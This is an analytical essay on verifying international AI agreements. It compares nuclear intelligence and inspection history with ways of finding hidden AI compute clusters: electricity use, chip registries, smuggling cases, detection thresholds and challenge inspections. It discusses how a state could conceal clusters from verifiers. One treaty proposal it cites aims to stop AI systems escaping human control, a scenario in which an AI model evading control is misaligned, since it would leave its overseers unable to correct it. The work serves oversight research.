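The CIA accurately estimated the electricity use of secret Soviet nuclear plants. *Cold War Atomic Intel* recounts that the Soviet Union built closed cities for the plants in dense forests and left the cities off its maps. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA officer, had long wanted aerial photographs of the plants, partly because they would show how much electricity and cooling water the plants used. According to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, the State Department refused permission for a flight over the Urals in 1949. Researchers now propose much the same measurements of electricity and cooling water for AI data centers.

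Analysts eventually made progress using a magazine photograph, as Lowenhaupt describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967). In August 1958, his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the control room for the Urals grid. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters. Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, set out to identify each part of the diagram.

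He began with a long panel whose lines connected in the same pattern as those of a hydroelectric station he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had reported where two of the station's lines went, so he could identify the substation at the other end and continue from there. He checked the generator symbols against British visitors' counts of the generators at two power stations. Photographs from unmanned balloons showed where some of the lines ran. He inferred the locations of the nuclear sites from large substations that no city needed.

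The magazine had cropped out the lines north of Sverdlovsk, but according to an official history, one of them ran 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a gaseous diffusion plant. In all, he used at least 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

In April 1959, Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high. Reeves had also estimated that up to 100 MW went to a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. The CIA knew that this complex existed but not what it did, until the U-2 pictures showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

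The method would work much less well for finding a cluster in a factory. The diffusion plant needed about 15 percent of the region's generating capacity, which the CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* later put at 6,500 MW. Reeves' margin of error was 150 MW, more than the draw of a 100 MW cluster. He also knew roughly where to look and could single out substations that had no obvious purpose, whereas a smelter's substation would not stand out in this way.

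### Inspections that looked in the wrong place

The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq for years before the war. At Tuwaitha, the country's declared research center, inspectors visited two reactors while Iraqi engineers developed separators elsewhere on the site. The agency's task was to account for declared nuclear material, not to search every building. It could ask for special inspections, but Davis and Kay found no record that any government had requested one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it.

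Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early IAEA inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though each secret program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a weapon that governments greatly strengthened the system.

| Area | Earlier practice | After the reforms |
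|---|---|---|
| Notice of new plants | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | as soon as the state decides to build |
| Access | mainly declared nuclear material and facilities | also some non-nuclear sites, and suspect sites with less political difficulty |
| Sampling | mainly measurements of declared material | also swabs and other samples that can reveal undeclared work |
| Intelligence | the agency declined to work with intelligence services | governments can pass on tips |

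States had to accept some of these changes individually, and Iran accepted two of them only in 2003. It agreed to the earlier notice in February, so it did not have to report the Natanz plants when it started building them in 2001. The wider access came through an agreement called an Additional Protocol, which Iran had not signed when inspectors first asked to take samples at Kalaye. It signed in December, and the IAEA used the new access at the workshop the following month (IAEA, 2004).

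Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If there were three attempts, a system that detects only half of violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

For AI, Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system whose powers governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. But the nuclear system expanded largely because Iraq had exposed its weaknesses, and with an AI agreement, governments might not get such a warning before a violator had finished training a dangerous model.

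### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Environmental sampling would not help to find an AI cluster, because chips leave no radioactive particles. At Kalaye, uranium particles remained after Iran had removed the centrifuges and rebuilt the rooms. If the owner of an AI cluster removed the chips before a challenge inspection, the inspectors might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes. They could then tell that the site had used a lot of electricity, but not what had used it. Moving the chips would not take an enormous convoy, since 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. One of Iraq's magnets, by comparison, weighed more than 50 tons.

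AI equipment is also harder to control than nuclear material. Baker explains that nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because they are rare and radioactive, and because obtaining them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. An AI cluster uses chips, servers, transformers and chillers that companies routinely buy for lawful purposes. Tarmiya also used ordinary industrial parts, and the purchases did not reveal the plant.

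Electricity is where a searcher has the advantage. Suppose that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and that a simple centrifuge uses 100 kWh per unit. Spread over a year, the average power is

5,000 × 100 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 57 kW.

Cooling and other equipment would add to this, but 10,000 H100s need about 300 times as much power. Davis and Kay consider even a hall with 1,000 centrifuges relatively easy to conceal, and Iraq's experience supports this. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Rashdiya Site* (2003) records that nobody outside Iraq identified the country's main centrifuge site before the war, so it escaped the bombing. Methods based on heat and power should therefore work better for AI clusters than for centrifuges, but they will not work if analysts do not recognize what they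 are seeing, as happened at Tarmiya.

Searchers would have much less time to catch a violator's training run in progress than to catch a hidden enrichment plant in operation. An enrichment plant normally has to run for a year or more to produce a useful stock of material, but a training run may need only ninety days. Even Tarmiya, which stayed hidden for the shortest time of any site in the table, went undetected for more than five times that long. An AI developer would also need time to equip the building, so the project would have to stay hidden for longer than the training run itself.

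### Sites that nobody has found

Nobody can tell from known cases how often concealment succeeds, because the sites that remain hidden cannot be counted. Iran's enrichment plant near Qom illustrates the problem. FDD (2019), an American think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, studied documents from an Iranian nuclear archive seized in 2018. It concluded that the plant had begun as a secret military project called Al Ghadir, which neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA seemed to have known about. Western intelligence had discovered the plant years before the seizure, but without the archive, the plant's military origins might have stayed secret.

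Secrecy can also make detection look less effective than it is. Intelligence agencies rarely announce what they have found, and the public did not learn of Kangson until long after American analysts had started watching it. The list of famous cases omits most false leads as well. In October 2003, for example, IAEA inspectors followed up published reports of enrichment at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, in western Tehran. They visited three locations and saw no work they could link to enrichment.

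The public record contains suspicions of hidden AI clusters but no confirmed case comparable to Tarmiya. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that China's new military command complex could conceal a data center for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He notes that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, shows signs of underground construction and has an official purpose that justifies tight security. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

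These features would make the complex a plausible hiding place, but they do not show that anything is hidden there. In what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence if it had such a program, which may be true but applies equally to any other secure site in China. At Kangson, by contrast, a defector's account led researchers to a particular building, and the two sides disagree about features that an inspector could check.

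## Chip counts and smuggling cases

Every AI chip in a hidden cluster has a history of manufacture, sale and shipment, so an analyst can look for missing chips instead of a suspicious building. The calculation is simple:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips traced to known owners or sites

The result is a rough limit on how much computing could be hidden. It takes little work to calculate and doesn't require satellites, but its accuracy depends on the two estimates that go into it.

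### Where the world's AI chips are, on paper

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that divides the world's AI chips among companies. They start with 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips untraced. They treat that number as an approximate limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

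They write "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is lower. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of about a million H100-equivalents and called it around 5 percent of the total, which puts the total near 20 million. *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, quotes a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, close to the 1.12 million above.

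The table breaks down the 20.2 million. Its first three rows come from separate Epoch estimates for the end of 2025, and they total the 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count as traced.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 0.85 million | 4% |
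| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

These totals are already old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, it reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes with Google.

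### Unknown owners and hidden sites

Most of the chips in the last row probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has tried to list. Epoch AI thinks the majority may belong to "neoclouds", the dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Others belong to businesses that run their own models and to research centers such as the American national laboratories. The row also includes some owners that Epoch can identify. Tesla, for example, told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, but Epoch puts it under "Other" to keep its charts simple.

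The opposite mistake, assuming that chips with known owners can't be in a secret site, is more serious for a search. Epoch AI's database records who owns chips, not where they are, and its survey of satellite images had located less than half of the world's AI computing by December 2026. A government that wanted a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could take the chips from a company that had bought them legally. This would use less than 1 percent of the chips that Chinese companies acquired through official channels, and it would not change the number of chips with unknown owners.

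Koopmanschap and Barten's limit therefore holds only if the known owners can show where their chips are. It is also too high to constrain a violator much. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, a million H100s would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, so an owner who put them all in one place would be easier to catch by other means. But the owner could instead split them into a hundred clusters of 10,000.

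### An error larger than the cluster

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is

100,000 ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 0.5 percent

of the total. To find it by subtraction, an analyst would need to know both the number produced and the number traced very precisely. If the errors in the two figures were independent, each figure would have to be accurate to about 0.4 percent for the typical error in the difference to be as small as the cluster. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, the requirement would be ten times stricter.

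Public estimates are not nearly this precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the production figures, estimates them from chip makers' revenue and average prices. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Errors for individual chips and quarters partly cancel when Epoch adds up the estimates, but some gaps in the data are still much larger than a cluster.

| Gap or uncertainty | H100-equivalents | Clusters of 100,000 |
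|---|---|---|
| One data error that Epoch corrected in April 2026 | 1 million | 10 |
| Chips sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 | 4 million | 40 |
| Width of the range for chips smuggled into China | 1.3 million | 13 |
| One percentage point of Nvidia's sales assigned to the wrong customer | at least 100,000 | 1 |

The figure for chips not yet running comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. The last row follows from Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing, which is more than half.

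That row matters because Epoch traces most Nvidia chips through company accounts, not by counting them. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide this among them. Epoch raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11 percent to 13 percent because Meta's total spending had grown so quickly. That adjustment is a sensible judgment about a company's finances, but a Verifier could not use it to prove that 100,000 chips were missing.

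Epoch also omits chips from smaller designers, Nvidia's unsold inventory and the retirement of old chips. Leaving out retirements raises its estimate of the total, while the other two omissions lower it.

Governments could track chips much better if chip makers gave them sales records and serial numbers. Inspectors could then look for particular chips instead of estimating how many exist. Imprecise estimates are a serious problem when trying to catch a violator with public data, but they would matter much less with a registry that lists every chip.

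### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend putting most of the effort into such a registry. They doubt that searchers could reliably find every data center that matters. If a developer can divide a training run among sites with 5,000 chips each, a Verifier has to find sites of about 6 MW. They think a state that already had the chips could hide sites of that size fairly easily.

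They also argue that data centers are the wrong thing to regulate. More than 80 percent of data centers' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who had to visit them all would waste most of their time. They would also have to enter some buildings that hold a government's classified networks, and no state wants foreigners in those buildings.

Their remaining argument is that inspectors could record each advanced chip when it leaves the plant and follow it to a registered data center, because fewer than 20 plants make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They think no state could secretly build a plant for leading AI chips today.

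The simplest version of tracking needs no new technology. Owners would declare their chips, inspectors would check a random sample against the registry, and cameras would show whether anyone removed them. In a more advanced version, each chip would report its location. Several servers would time the chip's replies, and since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key so another chip couldn't answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would withstand a determined state, and they expect secure replacements to take at least two years.

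If all of this worked, searches for hidden data centers would be needed mainly at the start of an agreement, because no new chips could reach them afterwards. But some 20 million H100-equivalents were already in circulation by the end of 2025, and no central registry had recorded where they went after leaving the factory. Scher and Thiergart concede that the initial count could be quite difficult, and that a lost or stolen chip is hard to find. If the total number of chips kept doubling every nine months, those sold before tracking began would be only a quarter of that number after 18 months. But they would still work, and 10,000 of them could perform a training run that the agreement prohibited.

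Chinese domestic production is another gap in chip counts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even a few percent of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power. If the world's stock grows by 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia makes half of them, 4 percent of Nvidia's output is 600,000 H100-equivalents. Other states could not check Huawei's output from records in Taiwan or the United States, so they would need inspectors in Chinese plants.

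Scher and Thiergart recommend searching for buildings as well as counting chips. They think the search may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips are of concern. The two methods also complement each other. If a registry showed that 10,000 H100s had disappeared, searchers would know roughly how much power and cooling to look for.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls provide a partial test of chip tracking, because Nvidia, customs officers and prosecutors have had reasons since 2022 to find out where restricted chips went.

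Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. In its estimate of who owns the world's chips, Epoch assumes that none of the smuggled chips were wrongly credited to the largest buyers. Most are therefore probably counted in the "everyone else" row of the first table, where they would make up about a fifth of that row's total.

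Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first collected indictments and press reports about chips leaving lawful supply chains, which together describe 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling brought the estimate to about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gave about 700,000.

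The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on guesses about what went undetected. For the indictments and press reports, Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch says it can't tell from the evidence whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 80 percent. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000, and the allegations in both were still unproven in court when Epoch published its report.

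### Allegations, charges and a guilty plea

The Hao Global case has the firmest legal outcome in Epoch's list, though it is one of the smaller cases. A plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The charges in the largest case are still unproven. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an article by the British think tank BISI, reports that US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors accuse him and others of diverting servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia and of deceiving auditors. The often-quoted figure of $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that went to a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 141,000 for the whole amount,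 and would fill almost three clusters of 10,000.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small-scale example of chip accounting. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites, a difference of 50,000 processors, or around 111,000 H100-equivalents. Some of them could have been in storage or on their way to a data center, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none went to China. Subtraction worked better for Megaspeed than it does for the whole world because both numbers came from records of actual equipment and the gap was more than a third of the imports.

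The public evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that the company was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The servers were reportedly moved from data centers outside China after an inspection there. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. If the report is right, the inspection could confirm only where the servers were that day. Scher and Thiergart want cameras to monitor servers continuously because a single visit has this limitation.

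The table compares the ways in which these and other cases became public.

| Case | Reported amount | How it became public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | US criminal case | plea deal |
| Supermicro | 29,000–141,000 H100-equivalents | US indictment | charges |
| Megaspeed | up to 111,000 H100-equivalents | import records compared with a count at its sites | press allegation |
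| DeepSeek | not established | unnamed sources | press allegation |
| Black market, spring and summer 2025 | $1 billion, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents | sales contracts, company documents and interviews | press report |
| Servers sent from Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion gap | customs figures of the two countries | statistical inference |

The black-market figure comes from a Financial Times investigation, summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Some of these chips may also be included in the Supermicro case, so the rows should not be added together. Another investigation, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), draws on private messages about shipments to China and Russia.

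Customs data provides evidence of possible smuggling through Malaysia without relying on informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could goods that only passed through a Malaysian port or servers that the two countries classified differently. Customs data also can't show which servers contained AI chips. Malaysia knew of American concern by March 2025, when its trade minister said that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

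Most of this evidence depends on the chips being sold openly. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Buyers often ordered a few hundred chips at a time. A government that wanted to fill a secret cluster could take chips from companies it controls without advertising for them, which would remove the traces that journalists followed.

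The cases also became public slowly. About ten months passed between the deliveries in the Supermicro indictment and the arrests. Investigators may have known much earlier, since Epoch notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the front company and the public charges. The evidence usually traces chips only as far as a broker or front company, so it shows that they left the lawful market but seldom which building they are in.

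### What buyers publish themselves

Public tenders can fill part of that gap because they may name the buyer, the equipment and the site. In July 2025, Bloomberg used tenders, investment approvals and company filings to report that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers in the deserts of western China. That is more chips than a 100,000-chip cluster would hold, and the plans were visible in documents that the companies and local authorities had produced for ordinary reasons. The documents showed what the companies wanted to buy, but did not show that anyone had delivered it. A developer may also name a sought-after chip to attract investors and later settle for another.

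Records of completed purchases are better evidence. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

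At roughly $30,000 a chip, those shipments would be about 450 chips. Together with the universities' purchases, that is about 5 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named. The small purchases still show that institutions with military ties left a public record of buying equipment that the United States had forbidden anyone to sell them. They had little reason to hide a purchase that broke only American law. If a secret cluster violated an agreement that China had signed, its buyer would have every reason to keep the contract out of public records.

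## Estimates of the smallest cluster that could be found

Counting chips gives a rough limit on the total that could be hidden, but negotiators also need to know how small a single site can be before a search is likely to miss it. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate this size by rating detection methods against clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They rated the methods both for an owner who tries to hide the cluster and for one who doesn't.

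The estimate for each physical method depends on the trace that distinguishes a data center from an ordinary building and how that trace weakens as the site shrinks. For satellites, the trace is the cooling plant. The ratings are judgments, not measured probabilities, because they are based mainly on manufacturers' brochures, building surveys and published counts of data centers.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
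|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, no concealment | works | works | fails | fails |
| Aircraft and drones, no concealment | works | works | partly works | fails |
| Electricity records, no concealment | works | partly works | partly works | fails |
| Any one of these, with concealment | partly works | fails | fails | fails |

From this they conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. This means that nobody has shown that a hidden cluster of 50,000 would be found, not that it would probably escape detection.

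They expect documents and informants to help less at smaller sites too, because a small site employs fewer people and attracts less publicity.

The 10,000 figure rests on one open study, the small test of Clymer's classifier. Even less evidence supports the figures for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment "under-investigated", and they based their ratings of it on reasoning about what an owner could do, such as generating power off the grid or closing the airspace. No experiment has compared disguised sites of different sizes.

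A cluster inside a working factory probably belongs in the bottom row of the table even if its owner does nothing else to hide it, because cooling towers would not look odd at a factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the search for hidden sites with two other tasks, stopping misuse of the chips that inspectors already watch and making sure that new chips go to monitored sites. They expect the search to fail first as the compute threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to find. Inspectors can watch declared chips in clusters of any size, and a secret chip plant would be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied. They still don't recommend concentrating research on the search, because progress on the other tasks may be easier.

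### How these sizes compare with proposed limits

Some proposed agreements limit how fast a cluster can calculate. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so

H100s allowed = limit in operations per second ÷ 10¹⁵.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from eight proposals, three of which limit a cluster's size or speed. The strictest of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, who want to halt development mainly because they fear AI systems could escape human control. The others are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

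| Proposal | Rule | Size in H100s | Compared with the 10,000 mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | monitoring above 16 H100s | 16 | 625 times smaller |
| Miotti and colleagues | license above 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | 100 times smaller |
| Aguirre | license above 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10 times smaller |
| Miotti and colleagues | ban above 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | the same |
| Aguirre | ban above 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10 times larger |

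The speed bans therefore fall at either end of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten are unsure about hidden sites. The licensing and monitoring limits are all below the size at which they think satellites could find even a site that nobody is hiding. An agreement would have to specify the precision, because the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Half as many chips would then reach the same limit, so a ban at 10¹⁹ would begin at 5,000 H100s.

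No search from outside could enforce the 16-chip rule on its own. Scher and colleagues do not rely on one, since they would have the parties gather their chips in monitored facilities. A single 16-chip site would also be a slow way to break the treaty. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations, above which the treaty would require monitoring of a training run, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, above which it would ban one. The limit is so low mainly to stop an owner from combining many small sites.

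The bans on large training runs allow a different comparison. To perform 10²⁴ operations within a year, an owner needs

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 80 H100s.

Breaking the limit of 10²⁵ proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues within a year would take about 800 H100s, and breaking the limit of 10²⁷ proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would take about 80,000. A search that found every site of 10,000 H100s would therefore catch anyone trying to break the 10²⁷ limit at one site within a year, but it could miss every site needed to break the two lower limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no method of finding hidden sites.

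These comparisons will change as technology improves. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every 13 months, so computing per megawatt grew by about a third a year. The amount of cooling equipment depends on how much power a site uses. If 10 MW is the smallest site that can be recognized by satellite, the smallest cluster that could be found would therefore grow at that rate from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 23,000 in three years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the limit.

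According to the same work, the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips by April 2025. A cluster of 100,000, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's uncertain range, would therefore have been among the largest in the world then.

### Combining weak signals

Several methods together might catch a cluster that no single method reliably finds. Wasil and colleagues call this a "Swiss cheese" model, in which one method covers the holes in another. A satellite may miss a camouflaged site, so they would add energy monitoring and human intelligence. They consider energy monitoring unproven in practice, and to corroborate it they would check customs records for imports of computing equipment to an area with suspicious electricity use. Financial records and intelligence could test a whistleblower's claims, which may be incomplete or false.

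Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. Of these, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence need the least new technology, and all three can help search for hidden sites. Harack and colleagues combine physical detection with human sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Harack plan includes satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblowers and interviews. The Baker plan is similar but leaves out power monitoring.

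None of these proposals attaches probabilities to the methods. Suppose, purely for illustration, that photographs have a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, electricity records 30 percent and thermal images 20 percent. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 72 percent.

Treating the detection methods as independent assumes that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. This assumption can fail at a cover facility such as a chip fab, because its ordinary chillers and steady power load may explain several signals at once.

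The next table keeps each method's average chance the same but assumes that half the hidden clusters have good cover and half have poor cover.

| Cover | Photographs | Electricity records | Thermal images | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 50% | 35% | 94% |
| Good | 20% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 20% | 63% |

The combined chance of detection falls from 72 to 63 percent. It would be 50 percent in the extreme case where the weaker methods succeed only at sites that the photographs have already exposed. The row for good cover is more worrying than the average, because a violator who could tell good cover from poor would choose the good cover. The methods would then detect about a third of violations, even though a test on a mixture of sites would have shown a detection rate of almost two thirds.

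Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is a fair assumption for a warehouse but a poor one for a chip fab. At a smelter, the two methods may complement each other better than independent methods would, because the images could show the added cooling plant where the power records are weakest.

An industrial site can hide several signs of a data center at once, but it is less able to hide evidence that comes from outside the building. A chip registry with 10,000 missing entries would look the same whether the chips were in a fab or a warehouse. But a state that controlled the utility, the customs service and the police could undermine several of these outside sources at once. Baker and colleagues' verification layers that rely on personnel have a similar weakness, because a small staff chosen for loyalty could defeat both whistleblower programs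 and interviews.

### Repeated chances over time

A search also gets more than one chance. If a hidden cluster has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, and the years are independent, the chance of discovery within five years is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

At that rate, it would take a little over ten years to reach a 90 percent chance of finding the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier may have to settle for that level of confidence. The chance of finding the cluster during a ninety-day training run would be only about 5 percent. Repeated searches are therefore much more likely to expose a long-running secret program than to find it in time to stop its first model.

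Good cover weakens this calculation as well, because it works every year. Suppose that half of the hidden clusters have a 40 percent chance of discovery each year and the others have none. The average in the first year is still 20 percent, but after five years searchers would have found only

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46 percent

of all the clusters. Most of the badly hidden ones would be gone, and further years of the same search would add little. Searchers could improve their chances by adding a new kind of evidence, such as a better thermal satellite or a defector, instead of repeating the old checks.

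### From a suspicion to a challenge inspection

All three verification studies include challenge inspections, as do six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Wasil and colleagues model their inspections on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and would let a whistleblower's report trigger a visit. Such a report could be especially useful at a large industrial site, because an informant could tell inspectors which building to enter, while an electricity record covers everything behind the meter.

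If inspectors asked for a visit after only one signal, they would catch more hidden clusters than if they waited for several, but they would also visit many more ordinary factories. The table uses the same three chances of detection and assumes that each method wrongly flags 1 percent of 100,000 ordinary factories, independently of the others.

| Signals needed for a visit | Chance of flagging a hidden cluster | Ordinary factories flagged | Time needed at 18 visits a year |
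|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 72% | about 3,000 | 165 years |
| At least two | 25% | about 30 | under 2 years |
| All three | 3% | probably none | almost none |

The rate of 18 visits a year comes from New START, the American-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent. Inspectors on those visits followed a fixed procedure for counting weapons and did not search suspect factories, so the rate only shows how much inspection two rival states have accepted before. An AI agreement could allow more visits, but probably not thousands.

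When combining signals, a Verifier therefore has a 72 percent chance of detection only if it follows up every alarm from every method. If it waits for a second signal before following up, it faces a manageable number of false alarms but misses three quarters of the hidden clusters. Shared cover makes this tradeoff worse, because an innocent chip fab could set off two alarms for the same reason.

A practical search would probably follow each alarm with inexpensive checks before any visit. Analysts could compare customs data, financial records and older photographs for all 3,000 factories, then request inspections at the few that still looked suspicious. This would preserve most of the 72 percent only if the checks rarely cleared a factory that was hiding a cluster, and nobody has measured how often they would.

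The inspection itself can also fail. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors need the host state's agreement, and seeking it may give the state time to hide the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the disputed site. That could be long enough to remove 1,250 servers, so an AI agreement would need faster access or reliable monitoring of the site's exits, which the convention also provides for. Inspectors would also need to know which building to inspect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 km² for the site of an explosion, but a search that broad would be far too intrusive in an industrial region.

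### A probability estimate for covert projects

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, seems to contain the closest thing to a probability model of a covert AI project. Clymer does not appear to have published one. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to delay superintelligence until 2040.

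The estimate concerns the number of chips that China could divert before the agreement starts, not the chance of finding a particular building. It assumes that China begins one year in advance and that both countries act competently, China in diverting the chips and the United States in carrying out the plan's policies. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (with 80 percent confidence) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

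What that means in chips depends on when the agreement starts.

| World total | 0.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 20,000 | 280,000 |
| 40 million (rough estimate for September 2026) | 40,000 | 560,000 |
| 200 million (assumed in the scenario for early 2029) | 200,000 | 2.8 million |

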